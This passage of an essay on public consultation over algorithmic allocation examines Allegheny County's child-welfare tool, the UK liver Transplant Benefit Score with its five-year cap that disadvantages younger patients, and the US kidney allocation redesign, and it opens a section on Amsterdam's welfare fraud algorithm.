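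Allegheny County's FAQ gives the number of consultation meetings and names some of the groups invited, but does not report what anyone said. It states that feedback "influenced the project throughout its development" without giving an example. The published ethics review and evaluations do not address whether a record of poverty should count as evidence of danger to a child.

Other parts of Pandey and Saxena's paper are weaker. They quote the FAQ on the three early meetings but stop before the sentence about the three open ones. Their list of "external stakeholders" matches the people the evaluators interviewed, including the county's own staff, and leaves out the consumer groups at the meetings. They say the recorded discussion was about data ownership, but the same evaluation also mentions racial and socioeconomic disparities. They write that the ethics review works "entirely within a framework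 of predictive accuracy", but Dare and Gambrill discuss consent, stigma and whether the services offered to families are effective.

A more serious problem is the evidence for the objections they believe the records left out. Their method called for one community-produced document per case to compare with the official ones, but all eight Allegheny documents come from the county or people it hired. They rely instead on a 2019 study by Brown and colleagues, which shows that families held the missing objection but not that anyone raised it at a meeting before the launch. In its 2024 summary, the county also recorded objections to the premise, including the wish to give the money to families, and then dismissed them. In that instance, the county had a category for the objection but did not act on it.

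Earlier critics put more weight on communities' lack of power than on how consultation was recorded. Pandey and Saxena cite Sloane and colleagues (2022) and Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, among work showing that participation can legitimise decisions that communities never had the power to contest. The order of events in Allegheny fits this criticism fairly well. The county had chosen predictive analytics before it hired the developers, and it invited people to the open meetings to hear about work already under way. In a 2019 press release, its director, Marc Cherna, described the tool as following "a lengthy community engagement process". If the problem is poor records, the county could publish objections in full and answer each one, but if it is lack of power, parents would need a way to block the tool or change its target.

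The minutes of the six meetings could help distinguish between these explanations. Lipton asked the county for them and many other documents in a public records request, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and the county sent files in reply. Pandey and Saxena's list of documents includes no minutes from Allegheny. If minutes exist and contain objections to scoring families on records of poverty, the later reports left those objections out. If they contain none, the parents who might have objected may never have attended the meetings.

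## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, unlike in Allegheny County, the published record includes an objection to the target from before the launch. It came from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease that only a transplant can cure. Three years before a national algorithm began to rank people waiting for a liver, the charity warned in writing that the algorithm would count only five years of survival and so undervalue transplants for the young. The algorithm went live in March 2018 with the five-year limit, and younger patients' waits grew longer relative to older patients'.

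### How the score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, used to offer most livers to the transplant centre for the donor's area, where doctors chose a patient, mainly by need. Since 20 March 2018, it has offered livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims of the change as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to nearby centres, whose doctors choose the patient. The national scheme matters more because brain-dead donors have supplied about three-quarters of the livers transplanted since the launch, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025).

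When a liver becomes available, the algorithm gives each compatible adult with chronic liver disease or liver cancer a Transplant Benefit Score. It uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and disease severity, and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs are on separate lists.

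Let $T_1$ be the number of years the patient would live with this liver, and $T_0$ the number without any transplant. The score is the difference between two predictions, which the developers call M2 and M1:

$$\text{Score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\min(T_1, 5)]}_{M_2} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\min(T_0, 5)]}_{M_1}.$$

The term $\min(T, 5)$ means that anyone who lives longer than five years counts as living for exactly five. The score is in days, so it cannot exceed about 1,826.

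The waiting-list half has the same decision-dependency problem as the child-welfare hotline, because nobody can observe $T_0$ for a patient who received a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, describes how the developers estimated $T_0$ from 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. Doctors mostly chose the sickest patients for transplants, so people tended to leave the waiting-list records when their risk of death was high. Without a correction, the records would have made waiting look safer than it was. The developers therefore gave extra weight to patients who were still waiting but resembled those who had received transplants.

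### Two patients and one liver

The following figures are invented, and for simplicity they treat each patient's survival as certain.

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with this liver | 35 years | 15 years |
| Lifetime gain | 32 years | 14 years |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The liver would give the 30-year-old more than twice as many extra years as the 60-year-old, but the score ranks the 60-year-old first. Both patients would outlive the five-year window after a transplant, so M2 is the same for both and their scores differ only because of M1.

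A slightly longer window would not change the order. With a limit of ten years, the younger patient would score 7 and the older patient 9. The older patient's gain stops growing at 14 years, so the younger patient would come first only with a limit above 17 years.

There is still a case for giving the liver to the older patient, who has a year to live. The 30-year-old has three years in which another liver might arrive, so this choice might save both. Ranking by lifetime gain would ignore that possibility. But a scheme that puts the older patient first is mostly following need, although its stated principle is benefit.

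### The warning of March 2015

A working group set up to redesign liver allocation had recommended the benefit-based score. On 11 March 2015, Walmsley (2015) responded for PSC Support in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*. Walmsley supported the benefit model in principle but objected to how it measured benefit: "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Walmsley added that the model would treat a young person's death as no greater loss than an older person's, and that long waits harm young people's careers and their chances of starting a family. A score based only on survival would miss the harm to careers and family plans, even if it counted more than five years.

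According to Walmsley, the designers' own modelling had predicted that fewer young people, fewer people with cancer and fewer people with PSC would receive a liver in their first year on the list. The median wait for PSC patients was "over 305" days, and the model could not estimate the mean.

PSC Support asked for a trial run in which the new system would produce offers alongside the old one, but nobody would act on the new system's offers. It also wanted at least three checkpoints in the first five years, with patients involved, and an assessment of the effects on younger patients. Two years later, NHS Blood and Transplant drafted a monitoring plan, *Liver National Offering Scheme for DBD Adult Donor Livers* (2017), which included a count of transplants by age group. Waiting times, however, would be broken down only by disease and blood group, so the planned figures would not have shown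 a growing gap in waiting times between younger and older patients.

Walmsley may have been more than a consultee. The Liver Advisory Group was the expert committee that had agreed the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), by the scheme's developers Allen, Taylor and colleagues, names an M. Walmsley as a member of the committee's core group until 2018. If this is the same person, the cap remained even though a patient representative who had identified the fault was in that core group.

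In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024), Narayanan, Wang and colleagues drew wider attention to the 2015 response. They could not tell why the developers had left the problem in place, and suggested that the developers might not have realised how severe it was. They also noted that the developers' 2024 paper listed the five-year cap among the score's limitations without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

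### Why the developers stopped at five years

The developers chose the five-year limit because "data were readily available" (quoted by Narayanan and colleagues), and data for longer periods were not. The dates support this explanation. The post-transplant model was built from 3,484 transplants carried out between 2006 and 2012, and the statisticians extracted the records in July 2014. By then, the earliest patients had been followed for only about eight and a half years, and anyone with a transplant after July 2009 for less than five.

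A lifetime estimate would therefore have required assumptions about later years, but the waiting-list model needed them too. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so there was little evidence for the last three years of the five-year period. In 2021 the statisticians replaced that part of the model with survival curves they had simulated from other registries and clinical knowledge. They could have tried something similar for life after a transplant. Walmsley's response even cited a 2007 study of life expectancy among British liver recipients.

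The cap also made predicted survival after a transplant similar for most patients. About 85% of transplant patients survive for five years, so average survival within the five-year window must be between 4.25 years, if the other 15% died immediately, and 5 years. Narayanan and colleagues put it at about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. They concluded that the algorithm was mostly assessing how long people would survive without a transplant, because a prediction that hardly differs between patients has little effect on their ranking.

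That undercuts the main argument for the new score. The older formula, the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), already measured severity from a few blood tests, and the developers had justified a more complicated system because it could account for survival after the transplant. Narayanan and colleagues found that this weakness was reported only about a decade after the algorithm was developed, in correspondence about a journal article.

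### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

The correspondence by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), showed a different fault. The waiting-list model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list means a lower score. In its first three years, excluding a suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, the model rarely allocated livers to people with cancer.

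The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the fault was hard to spot in either model's coefficients and became visible only when someone ran simulated patients through both. They suspected that the cancer patients in the data had been younger or healthier in other ways. NHS Blood and Transplant's figures support only the idea that they were healthier. The cancer patients were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their blood tests showed better liver function, and 4% of them were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 17% of the others. The original model also included only 660 cancer patients, with especially little data on what happened to them after two years.

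Raj and colleagues defended the score in a published reply. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some cancer patients a lower priority, but it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen predicted survival without a transplant.

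By November 2019, the committee that monitored the scheme had noticed that few offers were going to cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant then formed a group to update the model. Its eight listed members were six hospital doctors and two NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians. The group ran 14 simulations and judged them by deaths and removals from the list for each disease, the share of first offers that went to liver cancer patients, and total years of life. The listed measures did not include recipients' age.

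The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022. It used data from patients registered up to 2016 and the simulated survival curves, and it kept the five-year limit. Seven months later, NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of being in hospital from the model for patients without cancer. The agency could change the formula when its monitoring showed a problem, but it had not set up that monitoring to look for longer waits among young patients.

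### What happened to younger patients

Before the algorithm, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By August 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* had reported that the gap had grown to 156 days. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients might not die immediately but deteriorated while they waited, which made a successful transplant less likely.

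Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) examined the cause in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. They took the blood results and ages of 1,808 patients whom a transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002 and filled in the rest with representative synthetic data. They then calculated each patient's score. The table compares the medians for two age groups.

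| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard measure, yet the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant was only 26 days longer for the older patients.

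Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to make an offer likely. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to do the same. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further, telling the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill".

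These results suggest two separate faults. The cap excludes what younger patients would gain after five years. The waiting-list model also predicts much longer survival for younger patients than for older ones with equally severe disease, which lowers the younger patients' scores. That prediction may be partly correct, since older people may die sooner at the same level of liver disease. But Attia and colleagues warned that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. Extending the five-year window would not correct such errors.

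Patients had little chance of working this out from the information they received. In 2018 PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told people on the list to expect a letter about the new system, and described the score by its inputs, such as age and blood test results. Narayanan and colleagues see this as typical of public explanations, which list the inputs even though the target often matters more for fairness. A patient who read that the score took account of age might have assumed that being younger would help.

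Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and needed a liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the algorithm existed. She told the *Financial Times*, in an investigation recounted by Narayanan and colleagues, that she asked the health service for an explanation and was repeatedly told she would not understand it. She then found a web calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of Attia's co-authors. Using it, she could see how strongly the score favoured older patients without knowing anything about the statistics behind it. The scheme had no appeals process, and her doctors could not override the score.

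### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The developers had tested their choice of target before the launch. Allen and colleagues describe simulations that allocated livers by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them, and compared each with what had happened. Allocating by the difference did best, judged by deaths on the list and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Survival measured from the day patients joined the list also improved ($p = 0.005$). This is the fairest single measure because it covers both the wait and the operation.

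Attia and colleagues agreed that short-term deaths on the waiting list had fallen and added that death rates had become equal across age groups. This is the strongest point in the scheme's favour. Olive McGowan, NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, told the BBC that the priority must be to prevent deaths among people waiting. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group".

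Menon was right, since a higher place for one patient means a lower place for someone else. But the 2018 algorithm also moved people down the list when it shifted livers from younger to older patients. Those people had as much reason to ask for a justification as those who would lose places in a later revision.

Later figures make the improvement look less steady. NHS Blood and Transplant reported in October 2025 that, for each year's group of new patients since the launch, between 6% and 12% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The range before the launch was 10% to 11%. The pandemic may explain part of the variation since the launch.

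It is also uncertain how much of the early improvement came from the target. The algorithm was introduced with a national list, which let livers reach very sick patients in areas that had been short of them. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change or better assessment of need, rather than the prediction of benefit, saved the lives. A national list ranked by the old severity score might have done as well, but nobody tried one. The simulations cannot fully settle the matter, because any simulation that adds up the score's own predictions leaves out the years a 30-year-old might gain after the fifth year.

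Narayanan and colleagues did not want to abandon the algorithm. Wang, Kapoor and others had argued that developers should have to justify predictive systems such as those used in criminal justice. Narayanan and colleagues thought prediction might be justified for liver transplants, because livers are scarce, someone has to rank the patients quickly, and doctors can predict illness better than courts can predict crime. They suggested collecting better data or adjusting the scores so that the ages of recipients matched what society considers fair. They preferred both options to deleting age from the model, though they accepted that deleting it would be easier to defend to the public.

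### How the 2025 review asked patients

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and this time it asked patients about the goal itself. In March 2025 British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited people who had received a liver, people still waiting and their families to complete a survey. To prepare them, British Liver Trust set out three goals that a scheme could pursue:

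- *need*, which puts the sickest patients first;
- *utility*, which puts first those who would live longest after the transplant;
- *benefit*, which puts first those who would gain the most extra life.

The charity gave arguments for and against each one. For example, ranking by need is easy to understand and most countries do it, but the sickest patients may not live as long with a new liver.

The explanation was weaker on the point Walmsley had raised. It described benefit as "the most extra days of life" and said that the algorithm compares people's chances of being alive after five years, but it did not mention that this works against the young. The objections it listed to the benefit goal were that the sickest patients might miss out and that success is hard to measure. Someone who wanted young people to get more livers could easily have chosen "benefit", thinking it meant benefit over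 a lifetime.

The review was also still consultative, since NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers would make the final decision on its recommendations.

Seven patient organisations, including liver disease charities and support groups at transplant hospitals, responded jointly on 14 April 2025 in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Within a week, 103 patients and members of the public had signed the review. The organisations repeated that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people, and argued that enough data now existed to look beyond five years. They asked NHS Blood and Transplant to review how the algorithm weighted age, submit the calculation to peer review and publish the results of its consultation with patients.

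The organisations' other main demand was for the scheme to take account of quality of life on the waiting list. This would change the construct as well as the proxy, because no measure of survival captures quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, could do little except nap on the sofa by the second year. Another, who was 27, had privately planned to die if life got any worse. The organisations accepted that the algorithm had reduced deaths and that comparing quality of life across different diseases would be difficult.

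In September NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations at two webinars on the same day, one for patient charities and one for patients, families, donor families and the public. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) advertised the webinars as a chance to rate satisfaction with the recommendations and make final comments. The committee had already drafted its recommendations by then, so the survey and the April response were better opportunities to influence the target.

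### From benefit back to need

PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to the draft, is dated 29 September 2025 and refers to the draft's main recommendations by number. The committee proposed a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. The score should not use age as an "unadjusted variable". Patients should be able to appeal, and a public calculator should show them how the system ranks them. People whose diagnoses put them at a disadvantage could receive extra points.

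Walmsley had asked the designers in 2015 to measure benefit over a longer period. The committee instead proposed to stop using benefit as the main basis for ranking. This would be a smaller change than it seems, because the post-transplant half of the score had hardly varied. It would also avoid the need to predict survival decades ahead.

But it would not rank patients by the years they stand to gain. In the invented example, a score based only on the risk of death would still put the 60-year-old first, because that patient has one year left and the 30-year-old has three. Younger patients would benefit from the change in how the score handles age. In the Edinburgh data, the two age groups had the same median severity, so a severity score that ignored age would place them about level on average. Counting quality of life could help people of any age who are very ill for years without being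 close to death, as many PSC patients are.

PSC Support welcomed the draft but noted the committee's admission that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. If developers cannot build such a tool, the new score could fall back on risk of death, which the committee had recognised as an inadequate measure of need. The charity also asked NHS Blood and Transplant to let centres continue choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors had used that freedom to help some PSC patients whom the algorithm ranked low, and PSC Support wanted them to keep it until the new system had proved fair.

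The charity found it "deeply concerning" that changes agreed earlier had waited more than five years for implementation. In November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were still examining what effect the recommendations would have. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would begin, but gave no date for a new score. Ian Rowe, a co-author of both of Attia's papers, would lead the work with Lisa Mumford, who heads the agency's transplant statistics.

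Manas's bulletin also reported that each of the agency's organ advisory groups now has patient partners and, under revised rules, cannot hold a valid meeting without them. The partners can therefore insist on being present when the Liver Advisory Group discusses the next target, although senior managers still make the final decision.

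## Kidney transplants in the United States

The US transplant network planned to rank patients by the years of life they would gain from a kidney. Patients, doctors and lawyers argued over the plan in public, and the rules that took effect in December 2014 had a different objective.

When a donor dies without having named a recipient, software ranks the people waiting for a kidney, and their medical teams receive offers in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules, and the non-profit United Network for Organ Sharing runs the network under a federal contract. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on the waiting list, and deceased donors provided kidneys for about 11,000 transplants a year. Most people waiting can live for some time on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood.

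David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows the change. Robinson had co-founded an organisation that works on technology and civil rights. His research covered 1,500 pages of documents and about ten interviews, according to Le Clainche-Piel's review, *Aux algorithmes, citoyens !* (2024).

### Ranking by years gained

The old system ranked patients mainly by time spent on the waiting list. Some kidneys that could have worked for decades went to people with few years left, while some young patients received kidneys that soon failed, and then needed another transplant. In 2004 OPTN's board asked for a review of lifetime benefit as a basis for ranking, which led to a score called life years from transplant, or LYFT. Like the British liver score, LYFT was a patient's expected survival with a transplant minus their expected survival without one, which for kidney patients meant survival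 on dialysis. But LYFT had no five-year limit, so it favoured the young. It also favoured people with few other illnesses, who were more likely to be white and well off.

In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors discussed the idea at an airport hotel in Dallas. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate body that analyses the system, had simulated who would receive kidneys under the proposal. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), the transcript of a panel discussion about the book, gives the results that Robinson highlighted: the share of kidneys going to people in their 20s would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their 50s would fall by about half.

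Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, had looked after himself and kept his kidneys working into middle age. He said that under the new plan, he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if his kidneys had failed sooner. His daughters had inherited the disease and faced the same disadvantage.

In a talk published by Data & Society, Robinson said that the planners gave up a purely benefit-based ranking after this meeting. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) still included LYFT, asking for comments on a score that combined it with time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney. *Moving kidney allocation forward*, by Freeman, Matas and colleagues, reported that the American Society of Transplant Surgeons also had doubts about LYFT, which in its view raised many questions and lacked clear agreement.

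OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, published for comment in September 2012, says that OPTN dropped LYFT because people found it too complex. A patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so hospitals would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date. This explanation does not mention fairness to older patients. Robinson attributes the decision partly to objections like Grawe's. That seems right, but the practical objections may have mattered as much to the committee.

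### Age matching meets the law

People at a second forum, in St Louis in 2009, suggested matching patients and donors by age as a simpler approach. Under the design in OPTN (2011), 80% of kidneys would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The other 20% would go to the patients with the longest life expectancy, as calculated by a formula.

Robinson describes this plan as keeping everyone's chance of getting a kidney roughly where it was. But American Medical News (2011) reported the committee's own estimate that more than 1,100 kidneys, about a tenth of a year's supply, would go to people aged 50 or under instead of to older patients. Lainie Friedman Ross, a medical ethicist at the University of Chicago, called this discrimination against older people.

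In August 2011 OPTN received advice that age matching would break the federal ban on age discrimination, because it used age as an arbitrary cut-off. John Friedewald, who chaired the kidney committee, told KFF Health News that the objection came from the Department of Justice. The committee dropped age matching but kept the proposal to match the best kidneys to the patients expected to live longest.

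Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, a presentation to OPTN's board, put the successive ideas side by side.

| Proposal | Projected gain in life years, per year | Transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing of kidneys | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
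| Age matching alone | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching for the top fifth (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

By these projections, the legal objection alone led to the loss of 6,843 life years a year, or 45% of the gain from the 2011 plan. It also increased the share of transplants going to people over 50.

### The rule that took effect

The adopted system grades each kidney on ten facts about the donor and each adult patient on four: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. For a patient without diabetes or an earlier transplant, the survival score in the 2012 proposal is

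$$0.047\,\max(\text{age}-25,\,0) + 0.315\,\ln(\text{years on dialysis}+1) + 0.130\,[\text{not on dialysis}],$$

where the last term applies only to people who have not started dialysis. A lower score means a longer expected life. A 40-year-old not yet on dialysis scores $0.705 + 0.130 = 0.835$, which ranked in the best 8% of adults on the list. After five years on dialysis, a patient of the same age would score about 1.27 and rank at 17%, just inside the top fifth. Diabetes counts heavily, so that an 18-year-old with diabetes ranked at 12%, behind the healthier 40-year-old.

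Patients in the top fifth get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. A few groups still come ahead of them, including children, people who have donated an organ, and patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney. Patients in this last group had been receiving 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for people who were easy to match.

For most other kidneys, adults' priority depends mainly on waiting time. They get one point per year, plus extra points if they are hard to match. Waiting time now includes any years on dialysis before the patient joined the list. This helps people whose doctors referred them late, many of them from ethnic minorities.

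Priority for the best kidneys depends strongly on age. When Friedewald presented the plan, 97% of adults aged 18 to 25 on the list were in the top fifth, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and none of those over 55, who made up 46% of the adults waiting.

The survival score also differs from LYFT in that it predicts only how long a patient will live after a transplant. It leaves out how long the patient would live on dialysis, so it doesn't estimate the benefit of the transplant. It is also not very accurate. It correctly identifies which of two patients will live longer about 69% of the time, though using every available variable instead of the simpler formula raised this only to 71%. The committee used the score only to sort people into two groups.

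### What each objection changed

| Objection | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| LYFT would take kidneys from older patients | Dropped LYFT, also citing complexity |
| Predictions for every patient and kidney would make the system unworkable | Used a four-factor score, for the best fifth of kidneys only |
| Age matching could be illegal | Dropped it |
| The survival score uses age and predicts poorly (2012 comments) | Kept the score unchanged |
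| Credit for earlier dialysis would discourage early referral (2012 comments) | Kept the credit, because a cap would hurt minority patients most |
| One fixed blood-test limit should not decide who can take certain kidneys from another blood group (2012 comments) | Let hospitals set their own limits |

The objective changed before the formal comment period of 2012, in response to forums, earlier papers and legal advice, so patients who first heard of the plan that year had missed the debate over its objective. Once OPTN had published a complete proposal, comments could still change details such as blood-test limits, but 16 comments on the survival score did not change it.

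### What the simulations let people see

Grawe could object to LYFT without understanding survival models, because the chart in Dallas showed who would gain and lose by age, so anyone could see where they stood. The committee reviewed more than 50 simulations over the decade and published its results. Robinson argues that this gave everyone a shared set of facts, and that patients would have been shut out of the debate if each side had needed to hire its own statisticians. In Pennsylvania and Allegheny County, by contrast, much of the argument was over how to interpret the agency's figures about its own tool.

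Robinson also concedes that whoever runs the simulations has power over the debate, and the headline figure for the final plan illustrates this. OPTN multiplied the number of transplants by the typical recipient's remaining lifespan, which gave 136,296 life years under the old rules ($11{,}531 \times 11.82$) and 144,676 under the new ones ($11{,}365 \times 12.73$). The difference is the 8,380 in the table. But those lifespans include years that recipients would have lived anyway on dialysis. In the same simulations, each transplant added an average of 5.01 years under the old rules and 5.27 under the new ones, compared with staying on the list. Multiplying these by the number of transplants gives a gain of about 2,100 years. Both sets of numbers were in the published proposal, but the summary gave only the larger gain.

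### Transplants after 2014

Black and Hispanic patients gained from the new rules. In the first nine months, their transplant rates rose by 19% and 13% respectively compared with the previous two years, according to national registry records adjusted for differences between candidates. Robinson's later charts show the gap between racial groups narrowing, and Robinson attributes much of this to the credit for time on dialysis.

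The rate rose by 47% for candidates aged 18 to 40, but fell by 7% for those aged 51 to 60 and by 10% for those over 70. The share of recipients who were more than 30 years older than their donor fell from 19.4% to 15.0%, which was one aim of the change. Older patients therefore lost some access, but far less than they would have under LYFT.

### A race adjustment in the waiting-time rule

The redesign kept another proxy, an estimate of kidney function. Adults who are not on dialysis start to build up waiting time once they are on the list and their kidneys filter 20 millilitres of blood per minute or less. Laboratories usually estimate this rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. At the time, one common formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and an older one by 1.212, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average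 at the same measured kidney function.

If the formula gives 18 before any adjustment for race, a white patient qualifies, but a Black patient's result becomes $18 \times 1.159 \approx 20.9$, and the patient has to wait until the unadjusted figure falls to about 17.3. Credit for time on dialysis did not make up for this delay, because the lost time came before dialysis began.

In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a formula that does not include race. In July 2022 OPTN banned the use of race-adjusted estimates in calculating waiting time. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients on their lists whom the old formulas had delayed, and to apply for an earlier starting date for them. By March 2024, more than 14,000 people had had their starting dates moved earlier, by about two years on average.

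The correction depended on old test results. In 2013 the kidney committee rejected a request to backdate waiting time to the day a patient's kidney function fell below the limit, saying that reliable records did not exist. Ten years later, hospitals found enough records to do this for thousands of people. The correction could not help patients who had died or had never joined a waiting list.

### Who could take part

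OPTN's meetings were open, but people had to hear about them and get there. Grawe learned of the Dallas forum through a patient group for his disease. Another activist heard about the process from his kidney doctor, who sat on the policy committee. Robinson calls the outreach haphazard and does not recommend it as a model. OPTN names seven organisations that took part in the St Louis forum, four of which represented professionals. Anyone could comment on the 2008 paper, but its four main questions were about the strengths and limits of LYFT, the donor index and dialysis time, and none was about what the system should try to achieve.

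Patients and donors had some formal power. The network's bylaws guarantee transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. This gives them more power than a consultation would, but a quarter of the votes is not enough to block a decision. Le Clainche-Piel objects that participation was still limited to a few representatives whom the institutions recognised.

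An email from the network's chief executive, which became public during congressional oversight, compared public comments to a toddler's drawing that a parent puts on the wall. Robinson counters that many experts wanted to maximise benefit, did not get their way and were still angry years later. This is good evidence that outsiders had influence, though the experts also lost to federal lawyers and to surgeons worried about logistics.

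People who never reached the waiting list had the least say, and no change to how the list is ranked helps them. Regulators can close a transplant centre whose patients do badly, so surgeons have reason to turn away someone who may struggle to attend check-ups. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson recalled a surgeon saying that a "95% surgeon in a 97% world" would be shut down.

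The debate also barely covered geography, although where patients lived affected their chances more than their race or education did. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued in November 2017 because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone less ill there. Within days the network replaced the zones it used to allocate lungs. The change took longer for kidneys, for which OPTN (2019) proposed a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Baylor Scott & White Health's *Kidney Transplant Updates* (2021) reports that the circle came into use in March 2021.

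### Was a decade too long?

Narayanan and colleagues praise the process for exposing flaws the developers had not foreseen, but note that "a far worse system remained in place" during the ten years it took. Deborah Raji, who researches algorithmic accountability and spoke on the panel with Robinson, also warned that adding perspectives can cause serious delays.

Many years of life were probably lost to the long debate. If the 2014 rules had started in 2009, they would have added about 42,000 life years over those five years by OPTN's measure, or about 10,600 if only the gain over dialysis counts. But nobody had designed those rules in 2009. The leading option then was LYFT, which was projected to add three times as many life years but give far fewer kidneys to people over 50. Someone who wants to save the most life years therefore has more reason to regret the debate's outcome than its length,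 while on Grawe's view a quicker process might have adopted the wrong objective.

Robinson defends the time the process took by arguing that it changed what people thought was fair. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that people altered their opinions as they argued and ended with a "mutually tolerable compromise". About ten interviews can suggest such a shift but cannot show how widely patients shared it. Robinson also says that people were partly worn down. A process that ends in exhaustion favours those who are able to keep attending.

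The strongest argument against the delay is the dialysis credit. OPTN approved a trial of it in 2004, and three regional organ organisations had joined since 2006. When OPTN simulated the credit with a few other small changes and no longevity matching, recipients' typical lifespan hardly changed (11.72 years, against 11.82). Although eight comments opposed the credit in 2012 and the trial's effect on referrals was inconclusive, the credit did not depend on how OPTN valued young and old lives. OPTN could have introduced it nationally while the argument about age continued. Because OPTN put everything into one package, patients who had started dialysis long before joining the list had to wait for a debate that was mostly about other parts of the package.

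Some of the time went to analysis and implementation rather than debate or persuasion. Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues (2010), in *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee Meeting*, delivered simulations in January 2010 for a meeting held the previous August. The final plan took effect 18 months after the board considered it in June 2013.

### The next redesign

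OPTN is working on a replacement called continuous distribution. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* describes a single score that would weigh all of a patient's attributes together, replacing categories that put one group wholly ahead of another. People could see how much weight each attribute carried. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) lists goals the board added in September 2023, including wasting fewer donated kidneys and giving fewer to patients out of turn.

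Among the comments in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), one participant said that the new system closely resembled LYFT, which the community had rejected. Others asked whether small differences between scores would be meaningful. Data scientists at the United Network for Organ Sharing had similarly asked Robinson how many decimal places a score should have. They thought it would be more honest to toss a coin than to rank two patients by a difference in the fourteenth decimal place. When comments closed in March 2025, OPTN was still publishing updates on the project, and the 2014 rules, with the 2021 circles, still determined who was offered a kidney.

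## Welfare fraud detection in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did not have to rank its welfare applicants, whereas kidney patients have to be ranked because there are too few kidneys. In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented the applicants, advised the city to stop work on Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which applications to investigate. The Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. The city dropped some of the features the Council had objected to and tried the algorithm on real applicants in 2023.

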